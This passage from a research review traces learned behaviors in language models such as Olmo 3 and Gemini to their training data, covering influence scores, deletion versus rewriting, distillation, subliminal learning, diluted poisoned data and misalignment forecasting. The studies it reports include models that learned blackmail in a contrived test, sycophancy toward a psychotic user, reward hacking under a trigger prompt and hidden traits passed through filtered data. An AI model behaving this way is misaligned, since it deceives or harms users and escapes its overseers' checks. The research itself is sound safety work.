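which is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The method is a relative of the projection difference, but it compares two responses from the dataset and ignores how large the difference between them is.

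In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a questionable request and the rejected one refused it. One pair rewarded a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The researchers then changed the data and repeated the DPO training, testing each new model on 120 prompts from real conversations:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
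| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by gradient similarity or by a judge model reduced the behavior less than removing pairs chosen by the probe, although both methods did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a few pairs. Once built, the probe cost about \$30 to run on the full dataset, compared with \$320 for the gradients and \$500 for the judge. Removing or swapping pairs made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, and swapping also slightly lowered its score on mathematics problems.

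The 63% figure is the best evidence here about where the behavior came from. Swapping the responses removes the original lesson but also teaches the opposite one, so some of the extra improvement comes from new training. The 84% figure doesn't show that four particular models caused the behavior. The researchers selected models in four ways, each of which gave a different set of four, and the most effective set came from a variant of the probe. When many examples encourage the same behavior, removing any one of several different sets of data can reduce it.

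This is a harder test than one with planted examples because nobody has a list of the examples that caused the trait. The data also contained conflicting lessons. The lowest-ranked pairs rewarded refusals, including a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. A planted dataset usually contains a consistent bad lesson alongside harmless text, so a method can succeed by picking out the examples that differ from the rest.

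Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes a way to predict what DPO will teach by looking at which concepts are more active in the accepted responses than in the rejected ones. Applied to some 260,000 pairs used for Olmo 3, the method revealed that models learned to accept harmful requests framed as fiction, invent links on sensitive topics, and praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. The researchers could prevent the loss of safety without losing the gains in general ability, but they only partly reduced the invented links and could not fully remove the flattery about physics. As a check, they also planted mentions of goblins in the data. The trained model brought up goblins in about half its responses, and the researchers found and removed this habit, so success with a planted trait was a poor guide to success with the natural ones. Goodfire is building the method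 into a commercial product, but the dataset is public, so others can check the results. Ai2 (2026), the institute that made Olmo 3, says that Goodfire traced part of the loss of safety to individual examples.

### When rewriting works and removal does not

Removing influential examples had little effect in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, which studies whether models decline to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. The researchers ranked ordinary fine-tuning data by its influence on this behavior in four open models, then took 2.5% from either end of the ranking and deleted it or doubled its weight. Neither change worked reliably better than the same change to random examples, and some effects went in the wrong direction. The attempt to filter out Olmo 3's habits, described earlier, failed similarly.

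The researchers next kept the prompts but replaced each response with a statement that the question could not be answered. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model then declined. "Encouraging" and "discouraging" refer to the effect the influence scores predicted the original responses would have.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Encouraging" examples rewritten | "Discouraging" examples rewritten |
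|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

For every model, rewriting the selected examples worked better than rewriting random ones. Replacing the responses with confident answers had the opposite effect. The influence scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but those examples were probably not the source of the original behavior. Both ends of the ranking contained many prompts related to unanswerable questions, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Rewriting the responses to such prompts is a good way to teach a model when to decline, whatever the original responses had taught it.

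Deletion tests what the old responses contributed, while rewriting shows what new ones can teach. This difference matters to an auditor because deletion gave almost no sign that these examples were responsible. It may not matter to someone who only wants to change the model, but rewriting had drawbacks. When the researchers applied it to refusals of dangerous requests, one version roughly halved OLMo2-7B's score on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 0.52 to 0.25.

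### Tracing an ability to a region of the corpus

If scores for single documents are unreliable, averages over many similar documents may be more stable. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues used this approach in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026) to study where Olmo 3 learned to reason about people's feelings and intentions. This is an ability rather than a value, but tracing it raises the same difficulties. They sorted web documents by 24 topics and 24 formats, sampled up to 10,000 from each of the 576 combinations, and computed TrackStar scores for about 5.7 million documents. For each of four multiple-choice tests, they then averaged the scores within each combination. One test, SocialIQA, covers social reasoning, and the others cover science reasoning, social science, and science and mathematics.

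The pattern of influence for social reasoning across the 576 regions correlated at no more than 0.22 with the patterns for the other tests, which correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. The most supportive region consisted of short, conversational documents that the classifiers had labeled as literature in a customer-support format. It scored 16 standard deviations above the average for SocialIQA and below average for the other tests. This region accounts for about 44% of the variance in the SocialIQA pattern ($16^2/576$). Leaving it out would raise the correlations with the other tests to between 0.3 and 0.4, still far below 0.76, so the contrast does not depend entirely on this one unusual region.

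In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, an earlier version of the paper, the researchers write that a high score "suggests that a training region matters, but does not prove it". They tested this with unlearning, which trains a finished model to do worse on chosen documents while trying to preserve its other abilities. For each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random documents from the same topic, using three seeds. The table gives the median extra loss of accuracy from unlearning the influential documents rather than the random ones.

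| Test | Extra loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 1.60 |
| Science and mathematics knowledge | 0.20 |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 |
| Science reasoning | −0.26 |

The result for social reasoning is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect is small. The evidence for science and mathematics knowledge is weak, and the social science result is not statistically significant. For science reasoning, the random documents did slightly more damage.

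Even the positive result is weaker evidence of where the ability came from than retraining would provide. TrackStar gives a document a high score when training on it would push the model in a direction that helps with the test. Unlearning pushes the model away from the document, so it should tend to lower the test score even if the model learned the ability from other documents. Researchers would have to pretrain the model again without these documents to find out whether it needed them.

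## Why do some behaviors survive the removal of the data that seems to teach them?

Rosser and Lee fine-tuned Olmo 3 repeatedly to test whether they could remove seven habits by deleting the examples that seemed to teach them. The habits were using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning politically liberal, favoring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. Only refusal clearly changed in response to the deletions.

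### Deleting the top-ranked examples

Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the midtrained version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the released assistant's fine-tuning data. To save compute, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small correction to each parameter matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, their correction has about 3% as many adjustable numbers as the matrix.

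They ranked all the examples for each habit using EK-FAC influence scores, a probe, a comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning, and a language-model judge that scored each example from −5 to 5. They then deleted the top 10% of a ranking, or 25% in a second round, and retrained from the same starting point. Another model graded the retrained model's answers to 100 questions about the habit. For most habits, these deletions worked no better than deleting the same number of examples at random.

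The probe did seem to remove the habit of citing ethical frameworks. But that training run barely turned the model into an assistant, and the resulting model scored like the midtrained model on every other habit too.

Rosser and Lee deleted 2,500 examples at a time, and the retrained models used the phrase "your feelings are valid" as often as before. This is surprising because only about 0.2% of all the examples, or roughly 50, combine "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern".

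The researchers used a simpler test for bold type, which needed no ranking. They removed the bold markup from every training example, and the share of answers with bold type did not fall. The model must have learned to use bold type earlier, since the new training data contained none.

The researchers also trained models only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the habits appeared anyway, though bold type and validating feelings were less common. Refusal did not increase at all. It came back when the researchers added to the coding data the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal. Removing those examples lowers refusal and adding them raises it, which is good evidence that they teach it.

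### A control in which deletion worked

The deletions could have failed because the rankings were bad. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, a mixture that causes emergent misalignment. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Reckless examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
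|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation comparison | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly work when a behavior has a concentrated and recognizable source. EK-FAC beat random deletion by only 1.8 percentage points. Each model gave about 800 answers, so the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.7 points. EK-FAC's failure on the seven habits is therefore weak evidence about where they came from, while the failures of the judge and the probe are stronger evidence.

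EK-FAC also deleted more reckless examples than the activation comparison did, but left twice as much misalignment. Either some reckless examples cause much more misalignment than others, or the two training runs differed by chance.

The control was easier than the real task because Rosser and Lee deleted as many examples as there were bad ones, so a perfect ranking could remove the whole source. In the main experiment on the seven habits, they deleted at most a quarter of the data. If the habits are as redundant as the bad advice that Paulo and colleagues studied, deleting 25% cannot work, however good the ranking. Rosser and Lee tried deleting progressively more data for only one habit, presenting both sides, using the judge's ranking. The habit declined, but no faster than under random deletion.

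Their fine-tuned model was also a rough imitation of the released Olmo 3. It gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released model. A model trained on the full dataset, with all its parameters updated, might learn more from particular examples and change more when those examples are removed.

### Taught or elicited?

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the habits through a faint signal in nearly all the data, which no filter could remove. Or the midtrained model may already have the habits as part of an assistant persona that fine-tuning only elicits. The second explanation is plausible for Olmo 3 because its midtraining data includes Tulu 3, a set of assistant conversations that its developers later reworked for fine-tuning.

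Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning is not enough to show where a habit comes from. The midtrained model gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, so it may show a habit less often simply because it often fails to answer the question. Rosser and Lee therefore looked only at its usable answers, and separately made it begin its reasoning with "Okay," to put it in the role of an assistant. For some habits, this closed the whole gap between the two models, but a gap remained for bold type, refusal and validating feelings.

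In another test, they took answers in which the released model showed a habit, cut them off just before the habit appeared, and had the midtrained model continue them. It reproduced most of the habits, but not refusal or validating feelings. This test is biased toward the second explanation, because the opening of an answer may already lead to the habit. It shows that the midtrained model can produce the behavior, but not how often it would do so without that opening.

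The researchers also started from the pretrained model, before midtraining. This model almost never acted as an assistant (0.6% of the time), but after four times as much fine-tuning it showed mostly the same habits. Deleting the data that seems to teach a behavior now worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, and training on code alone produced less assistant behavior. Both results would be expected if midtraining normally supplies part of the persona.

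Elicitation therefore seems the better explanation for the political leanings and for the habits of presenting both sides and citing ethical frameworks. Fine-tuning probably taught refusal through identifiable examples. Validating feelings is harder to explain, because fine-tuning seems to have taught it, but deleting the obvious examples made no difference.

The coding experiment alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the answers in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, including the answers to coding problems. Training on code might elicit an existing persona, or it might pass on traits of the models that wrote the code. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter has to keep the prompts the same and change the source of the answers.

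### Changing who writes the answers

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes an experiment that trained the same student on different teachers. The student was the base version of Gemini 3 Flash, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, and the 10,000 prompts came from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. The researchers looked for three traits of the finished Gemini model: doubting that the year is 2026, resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressing distress when a user keeps calling its answers wrong.

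The student acquired the first two traits when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were the original answers from Olmo 3's data. The prompts and the student were the same, so the difference must come from the answers. This means that not just any assistant-like data will elicit these traits. Distress, however, depended little on the teacher, and it fell when the student trained on Olmo 3's prompts instead of Gemini's own.

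The researchers next looked for the prompts responsible. They selected 734 for which either teacher's answer mentioned a date, and varied the answers to those separately from the rest:

| Answers to the date prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Doubts about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Yes |

Gemini's answers to the date prompts are enough to produce the trait, but so are its answers to all the other prompts. This is overdetermination in a real training set, and it explains why deleting the date prompts has almost no effect. The second row therefore does not show that Gemini's date answers were necessary. More likely, Olmo's answers taught the student to accept the date and overrode what it had learned from the other prompts, which doesn't happen when the date prompts are deleted.

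Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that involved role-play. The student's rate of blackmail also increased when Gemini's answers were used for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, and Olmo's answers were used for the rest.

Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, reproduced much of this with openly available models. One teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre about 44% of the time. Conmy had it answer 20,000 of Olmo 3's prompts, and only four led to text that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China. A small Llama model trained on the remaining answers denied the facts about 35% of the time, up from 1% before training.

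Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from another teacher lowered the rate to about 5%, while adding the same prompts with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%. Blackmail also persisted after deletion in Conmy's experiments. Removing the role-play prompts left the student's blackmail rate at 26%, but rewriting the answers to those prompts with a better-behaved model cut it to 8.7%.

Students don't inherit everything from their teachers. When Conmy trained a Qwen base model on answers from a teacher that nearly always chose blackmail, the student almost never did. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, a study by the company CTGT, found that models that learned financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash did not inherit its censorship. The narrower subject may be the reason, but no experiment has varied only the subject.

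A trait may survive filtering simply because the filter misses some of the data that teaches it. A filter for distress may miss answers that are faintly gloomy, and a filter for China may miss a general attitude to politics. Conmy tested the first possibility by combining several passes of the filter, which nearly doubled the number of deleted answers. The student's average distress fell only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a scale of 0 to 10. Conmy also removed every answer that mentioned Gemma (the teacher) or its maker, and the resulting student no longer identified as Gemma but was just as distressed.

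### Subliminal learning

In some experiments, the training data has no meaningful connection to the trait. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to remove any reference to the trait and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy also came to prefer owls. The researchers named this subliminal learning, and according to Anthropic it can also transmit misalignment. The later peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports the same central result. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* notes that the effect also occurred with computer code and written reasoning, even in examples the researchers had checked by hand.

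The effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model, and a simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' mathematical argument shows why. Let both start from parameters $\theta_0$, and let $L$ be a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The teacher acquires the trait by taking one small step, $\Delta=-\alpha\nabla L(\theta_0)$. On any input $x$, its output now differs from the student's by about $J_x\Delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ describes how the output changes with the parameters. If the student takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters move by $\eta J_x^\top J_x\Delta$. The effect on the trait loss is

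$$\nabla L^\top\left(\eta J_x^\top J_x\Delta\right)=-\frac{\eta}{\alpha}\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2.$$

This is never positive, whatever the input. Imitating the teacher on numbers, or even on random noise, therefore moves the student toward the trait or leaves it unchanged. The argument fails if the student starts from different parameters, because its $J_x$ and $\nabla L$ are then different and the product can have either sign.

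Subliminal learning of this kind cannot explain the results with Gemini 3 Flash, whose teachers started from different parameters, or Conmy's results, which paired models from different families. It probably doesn't explain Olmo 3's habits either, since QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 are not versions of Olmo. Something in the meaning or style of the answers probably carries those traits, but nobody has identified it.

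Numbers can affect a preference even without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models to predict lists of random numbers but left selected numbers out of the loss. They selected numbers by their estimated influence on the model's stated favorite animal, and that favorite changed. The numbers that worked best varied between models and even between random seeds. A person reading the data could not have identified them, and a list made for one model would be of little use for another.

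Testing suspicious examples by training on them alone can also mislead. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a small model on examples of reward hacking that all carried a prompt calling for it. The model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before, so the examples would have seemed harmless. When such examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were clean examples with an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 16%, but only under the prompt that called for reward hacking. Clarke and colleagues think the contrast taught the model to associate the bad behavior with that prompt.

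### Recovering a hidden trait from gradients

A dataset's effect on a model may reveal a trait that reading the data does not. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) tested this idea on datasets from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which found that a teacher's fondness for something such as the United Kingdom can pass to students from other model families despite filtering. Each dataset has a clean counterpart from the same teacher without the fondness. Using a gradient-based method called GradDiff, Rosser and colleagues identified the hidden trait without being told what to look for.

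Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that for four datasets favoring the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Stalin, the method pointed to British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history, respectively. These are themes rather than names, but an auditor could follow them up. The summary also reports that replacing a well-chosen 1% of the answers with clean ones cut the rate at which the student mentioned the target from 63% to 31%, while replacing a random 1% left it at 61%. If these figures are right, the signal was less evenly spread across the answers than it looked.

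The themes also cast doubt on how well the trait was hidden. Conmy suspects that the original filters missed indirect associations, such as London with rain. British spelling would be a similar clue. The setting is also unusually favorable, because an auditor seldom has a clean version of every suspicious answer to compare it with. Barlark reports that the first attempts on more realistic problems failed.

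### Attribution decay in image generators

The experiments so far deleted groups of examples. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT instead studied the effect of a single source in an August 2026 *Nature Communications* paper. They found that the more images a generator trains on, the less any one of them affects a given output, a pattern they call attribution decay.

To measure this without retraining, they built a generator from many smaller models, each trained on a different part of the data. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an early form of the method. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Here each smaller model predicts the noise, and the generator uses the average of their predictions. To see what the generator would have produced without image $k$, the researchers switch off every smaller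 model that trained on $k$ and run the process again from the same random noise.

This works because each image is used to train a different combination of components. With four components and two per image, there are six possible combinations. Switching off the two components trained on one image leaves two others, and every other image was used to train at least one of those. The number of combinations grows quickly as components are added. Twenty components, with ten per image, would be enough for 184,756 images.

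Dai and Gifford regenerated each output once for every possible deletion and recorded the largest change,

$$r=\max_k\, d(y,y_{-k}),$$

where $y$ is the original image, $y_{-k}$ is the version without source $k$, and $d$ measures how different they are. They call $r$ the counterfactual radius. According to WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, a release about the study, they trained 24 such generators on between 256 and more than 160,000 images, and the radius shrank as a power of the size of the training set. The source $k$ could also be all the works of one artist. One set of images reproduced by Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, shows an output along with its versions without each of 744 artists.

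The method is exact in that the components still running retain nothing of the deleted image. However, it also discards whatever the removed components had learned from the rest of their data, so the result is not quite the generator that retraining would have produced. Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the test at small scale with 1,282 separately trained models and found the same decay. The decay also persisted when they deleted a fixed fraction of the data instead of a single image, so the shrinking share of the data removed by each deletion does not fully explain it.

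They conclude that if no single deletion changes an output, the output cannot be attributed to any of the data. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), an earlier version of the work, calls such outputs "unattributable". But the measurements don't justify saying that the data isn't responsible, because the same "but for" reasoning would clear each of the assassins. In Yavuz's example, a generator trained without any painting by David Hockney might still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* because the data contains parodies and echoes of it. Deleting the original would then change little, even though the image would owe a great deal to Hockney.

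### From images to language models

The same decay probably occurs for many language model behaviors, since a larger corpus usually contains more examples that teach the same behavior. The evidence of redundancy is in one respect stronger for Gemini's date confusion and Olmo 3's habits than in the image study, because these behaviors survived the deletion of hundreds or thousands of examples at once.

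The measured rate of decay should not carry over to language models, however. Dai and Gifford's largest training set had about 160,000 images, and they measured how much a whole image changed. A similar measure for text could miss important differences, because replacing "yes" with "no" changes very little of an answer but may reverse the decision. Language models also don't consist of components that were each trained on a known part of the data, and building one that way would probably make it worse or more expensive.

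Some behaviors can be traced to specific data even when the training set is very large. If a fact appears in only a few documents, a model trained without them may not learn it. A small, distinctive set of fine-tuning examples can also have a large effect on a model already trained on trillions of tokens, as the refusal examples did in Olmo 3.

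## At which stage of training does a model acquire its values?

Researchers may be able to find the stage of training that taught a model a value even when nobody can find the examples that did. They can evaluate the checkpoints saved after each stage, or they can alter one stage, rerun the later stages and compare the finished models.

Write $B(a)$ for how strongly a model shows a value after a first stage with data $a$, and $B(a,b)$ for how strongly it does so after a second stage with data $b$. Comparing checkpoints gives

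$$B(a,b)-B(a),$$

which is how far the value moved during the second stage. Altering the first stage gives

$$B(a,b)-B(a',b),$$

which is the difference that $a$ makes to the finished model when compared with $a'$. The two can disagree, because $b$ may have a large effect only on a model that has already trained on $a$. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, point out that a single sequence of stages cannot separate the effect of the latest stage from what the model inherited.

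### Olmo 3 after each stage

*Where do LLM values come from* compares checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The researchers ran the 43,960 queries described earlier on the base model and again after each of four training stages: SFT on reasoning examples, SFT on instructions, DPO, and reinforcement learning.

The researchers then ranked the 265 values at each stage using the Bradley–Terry scores introduced earlier. The version in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* adds a term for queries whose wording favors one side. Because only differences between scores matter, a value can fall in the ranking just because others rose.

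The ranking changed most during instruction SFT and DPO, less during reasoning SFT and least during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have had the least effect because its tasks rewarded only answers that software could verify. Safety-related values such as "trauma responsiveness" rose during instruction SFT, whose data included examples written for safety. They then fell during DPO, while values such as "luxury" rose. Goodfire's work on the same preference data also found a loss of safety.

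The results so far show only when the values changed. The researchers then ran a smaller version of DPO twice, swapping the accepted and rejected responses the second time. Values associated with refusing rose in the second run. Both runs used the same responses, so the choice of which to reward must have caused the difference. The swapped data also changed the values more, which suggests that making the model safer was easier at that point than making it less safe.

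### One change that looks like many

The changes in Olmo 3's values may partly reflect a change in how readily it refuses requests in general, which affects many models' rankings. For "intellectual property rights", for example, the answer that most favors the value is often a refusal to help copy something. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favorable example answers that were refusals. Among 12 leading models, Claude's value rankings had a strong positive correlation with these scores, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had a strong negative one.

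To remove this confound, the researchers built a second evaluation from queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse and example answers that contained no refusals. Changes in values still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly. Safety-related values therefore seem to change together even when refusing isn't an option, and the evaluation probably measures far fewer than 265 separate things.

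### Does preference training change values?

*Value Drifts* reaches a different conclusion about DPO. It tests the effect of SFT directly by fine-tuning the same base models on different data. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the change was nearly complete within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points. Each shift was toward the majority stance in the dataset's relevant examples, which were 72% neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca.

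Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' stances much less. One method, SimPO, still raised supportive answers about climate change by 27 points, so the researchers' description of the change as minimal is too strong. They suspected that stances changed less because the accepted and rejected responses in these datasets differ mainly in style. To test this, they wrote 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. Rewarding the supportive responses raised support for immigration by 53 points with DPO and 15 with SimPO. It had no effect with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point.

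The weak effect therefore came from the data and the algorithm, not from the stage itself. This probably also explains the contrast with Olmo 3, whose preference data sometimes rewarded complying with harmful requests over refusing them.

### How much a model yields, and on what

The answer can also depend on how researchers measure the behavior. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tracked how models yield to pressure across 741 checkpoints of 30 models. In one test case, a user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy and asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict. The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the researchers measure how much more often the model abandons the verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

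In Olmo 3 7B, this measure rose from 24 to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction-style data first appeared. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. Post-training typically moved it by only about 11 points, in either direction. Most of the models therefore yielded to users before any preference training, though people often blame that training for flattery.

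But post-training strongly affected which questions a model yielded on most. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern for the finished Tülu 3 8B, after accounting for how each earlier model answered without pressure. Predicting from Tülu's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a model trained from the same base by a different route removed only 19%. A checkpoint from just before the end of training will resemble the finished model, so the 85% is unsurprising. The 19% is more informative because it shows that the shared base did not determine the pattern.

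Pretraining also influences post-training. During post-training, some developers score a model's answers with a reward model, which they build from a pretrained language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the values of ten reward models differed according to the language model each was built on.

### Predicting the change before training

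Ranking examples by influence doesn't explain why a dataset has the overall effect it does. After DPO, Olmo 3 affirmed the beliefs of a user who appeared to be psychotic. The preference pair with the highest influence score for this behavior rewarded compliance, and the one with the lowest score rewarded refusal. The ranking doesn't explain why the pairs rewarding compliance had the greater effect. *Where do LLM values come from* therefore proposes a harder test, which is to use only the data and the model before training to predict how values will change.

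As in Goodfire's probe, let $d_k$ be the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected responses of preference pair $k$. For each value $i$, let $v_i$ be a direction computed from example answers that express it. The predicted change is the average projection over the $n$ pairs,

$$\hat\Delta_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} d_k\cdot v_i.$$

For SFT, each term in the sum is the projection difference described earlier. The method uses only the ranking of the predictions, so it can indicate which values will rise most relative to the others, but not by how much.

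In an early version of *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels reported a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes in values during Olmo 3's DPO. They also found that most of the change was a drop in refusals. When many values change together, a method that predicts this one shift correctly will rank most of them in roughly the right order.

The fuller study tested more models and datasets and found mostly positive correlations. A random 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, so the signal must be spread widely through the data. Using a separate embedding model to compare the texts worked well for SFT on general data but failed on a set of buggy code, where activations still gave a moderate correlation.

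Some predictions failed. In one preference dataset about harmlessness, the accepted responses were safer than the rejected ones, which suggested that training on them would make Olmo 3 safer. It made the model less safe, because the accepted responses were much less safe than what Olmo 3 would have written. Because of such failures and the refusal confound, the researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive".

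Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict bad behavior. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each. A failure counted as emerging if the model chose the misaligned answer significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and if the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning would produce. The final test used the five most capable models and datasets that had not been used to build the forecaster. Failures emerged in about 22% of its 426 cases.

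Leading language models did poorly when they simply read a sample of the data and gave a probability. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher forecast than a negative one, was between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. Models forecasting their own behavior scored 0.448. Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the task:

1. One language model searches the dataset and reports any patterns that might corrupt a model.
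2. Another rates how coherently these patterns push toward each kind of failure.
3. A logistic regression combines the rating for the failure in question, the highest rating for any failure, how often that failure emerges in general, and how often the model already shows it.

This system reached an AUROC of 0.801. Its average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always forecasting 22%. The regression relied almost entirely on one of the two ratings, the highest one for any failure. Like the predictions about Olmo 3, these forecasts seem to depend mostly on a single general tendency in the data.

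Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to filter UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, this filtering produced the least misalignment, or tied for the least, in all four models tested. But the results were mixed when they compared the filtering with deleting the same number of examples at random, and it had no clear benefit in longer simulated conversations.

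### A charter for dispatching ships

The most direct evidence on how training stages interact comes from *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which invents a world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter or maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The charter, which never mentions cost, excludes unqualified crews and then gives priority to those with fewer voyages that year, with further rules for ties.

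The researchers midtrained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about clerks who follow the charter. They midtrained a second copy on documents about clerks who maximize profit, and a third on unrelated text. All three then received the same instruction training, followed by fine-tuning on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. In one example, a voyage of difficulty 4 goes to a crew called Kest, the only one skilled enough. Kest is also the cheapest, at 405 coins compared with 510 for the next crew.

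The test used voyages on which the two motives led to different crews. In two further versions of the fine-tuning data, the motives also led to different crews in 164 of the examples (2%), and the answer favored either profit or the charter. The table gives the share of test choices that followed the charter.

| Midtraining documents | All examples fit both motives | 2% favor profit | 2% favor the charter |
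|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

The first column shows why comparing checkpoints can mislead. Before the final fine-tuning, the charter-midtrained model followed the charter only 33% of the time, partly because many of its answers were unusable. The rate rose by 57 points during fine-tuning, so comparing checkpoints would attribute most of the change to that stage. Yet no fine-tuning example favored the charter over profit. Replacing the charter documents with unrelated text lowers the final rate by 53 points, so the preference depended on midtraining even though it mostly appeared during fine-tuning.

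The second column shows how easily later data can override that preference. Of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, 164 (2%) fit only the profit motive. They outweigh the other 98% because those fit either motive, so a model that maximizes profit gets every example right, while one that follows the charter gets the 164 wrong. Increasing the midtraining from 190 million to a billion tokens raised the charter rate under this fine-tuning only from 13% to 17%.

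Baines and colleagues write that 2% conflicting data reverses the preference in either direction, but the results are less clear for the model midtrained on profit. With 2% of examples favoring the charter, that model still chose profit slightly more often (46%) than the charter (38%). It also chose the charter 39 percentage points less often than the model midtrained on unrelated text, so much of the effect of midtraining survived. Most of these results come from a single training run, and some models gave many unusable answers.

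The charter-midtrained model with a 13% charter rate answered questions much like the one with 90%, so an auditor who only questioned them would have missed the difference in charter rate. The two did about equally well on a quiz about the charter, recited its rules equally often when asked how they would choose a crew, and were about equally likely to favor rules over profit in general questions.

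### Rules that only the documents describe

Developers also hope midtraining will teach behavior they cannot demonstrate in later training. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models only on choices that followed the charter, but left out cases that depended on two of its seven rules. The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without charter midtraining. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with charter midtraining and 19% without it. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the midtraining documents described these two rules without worked examples.

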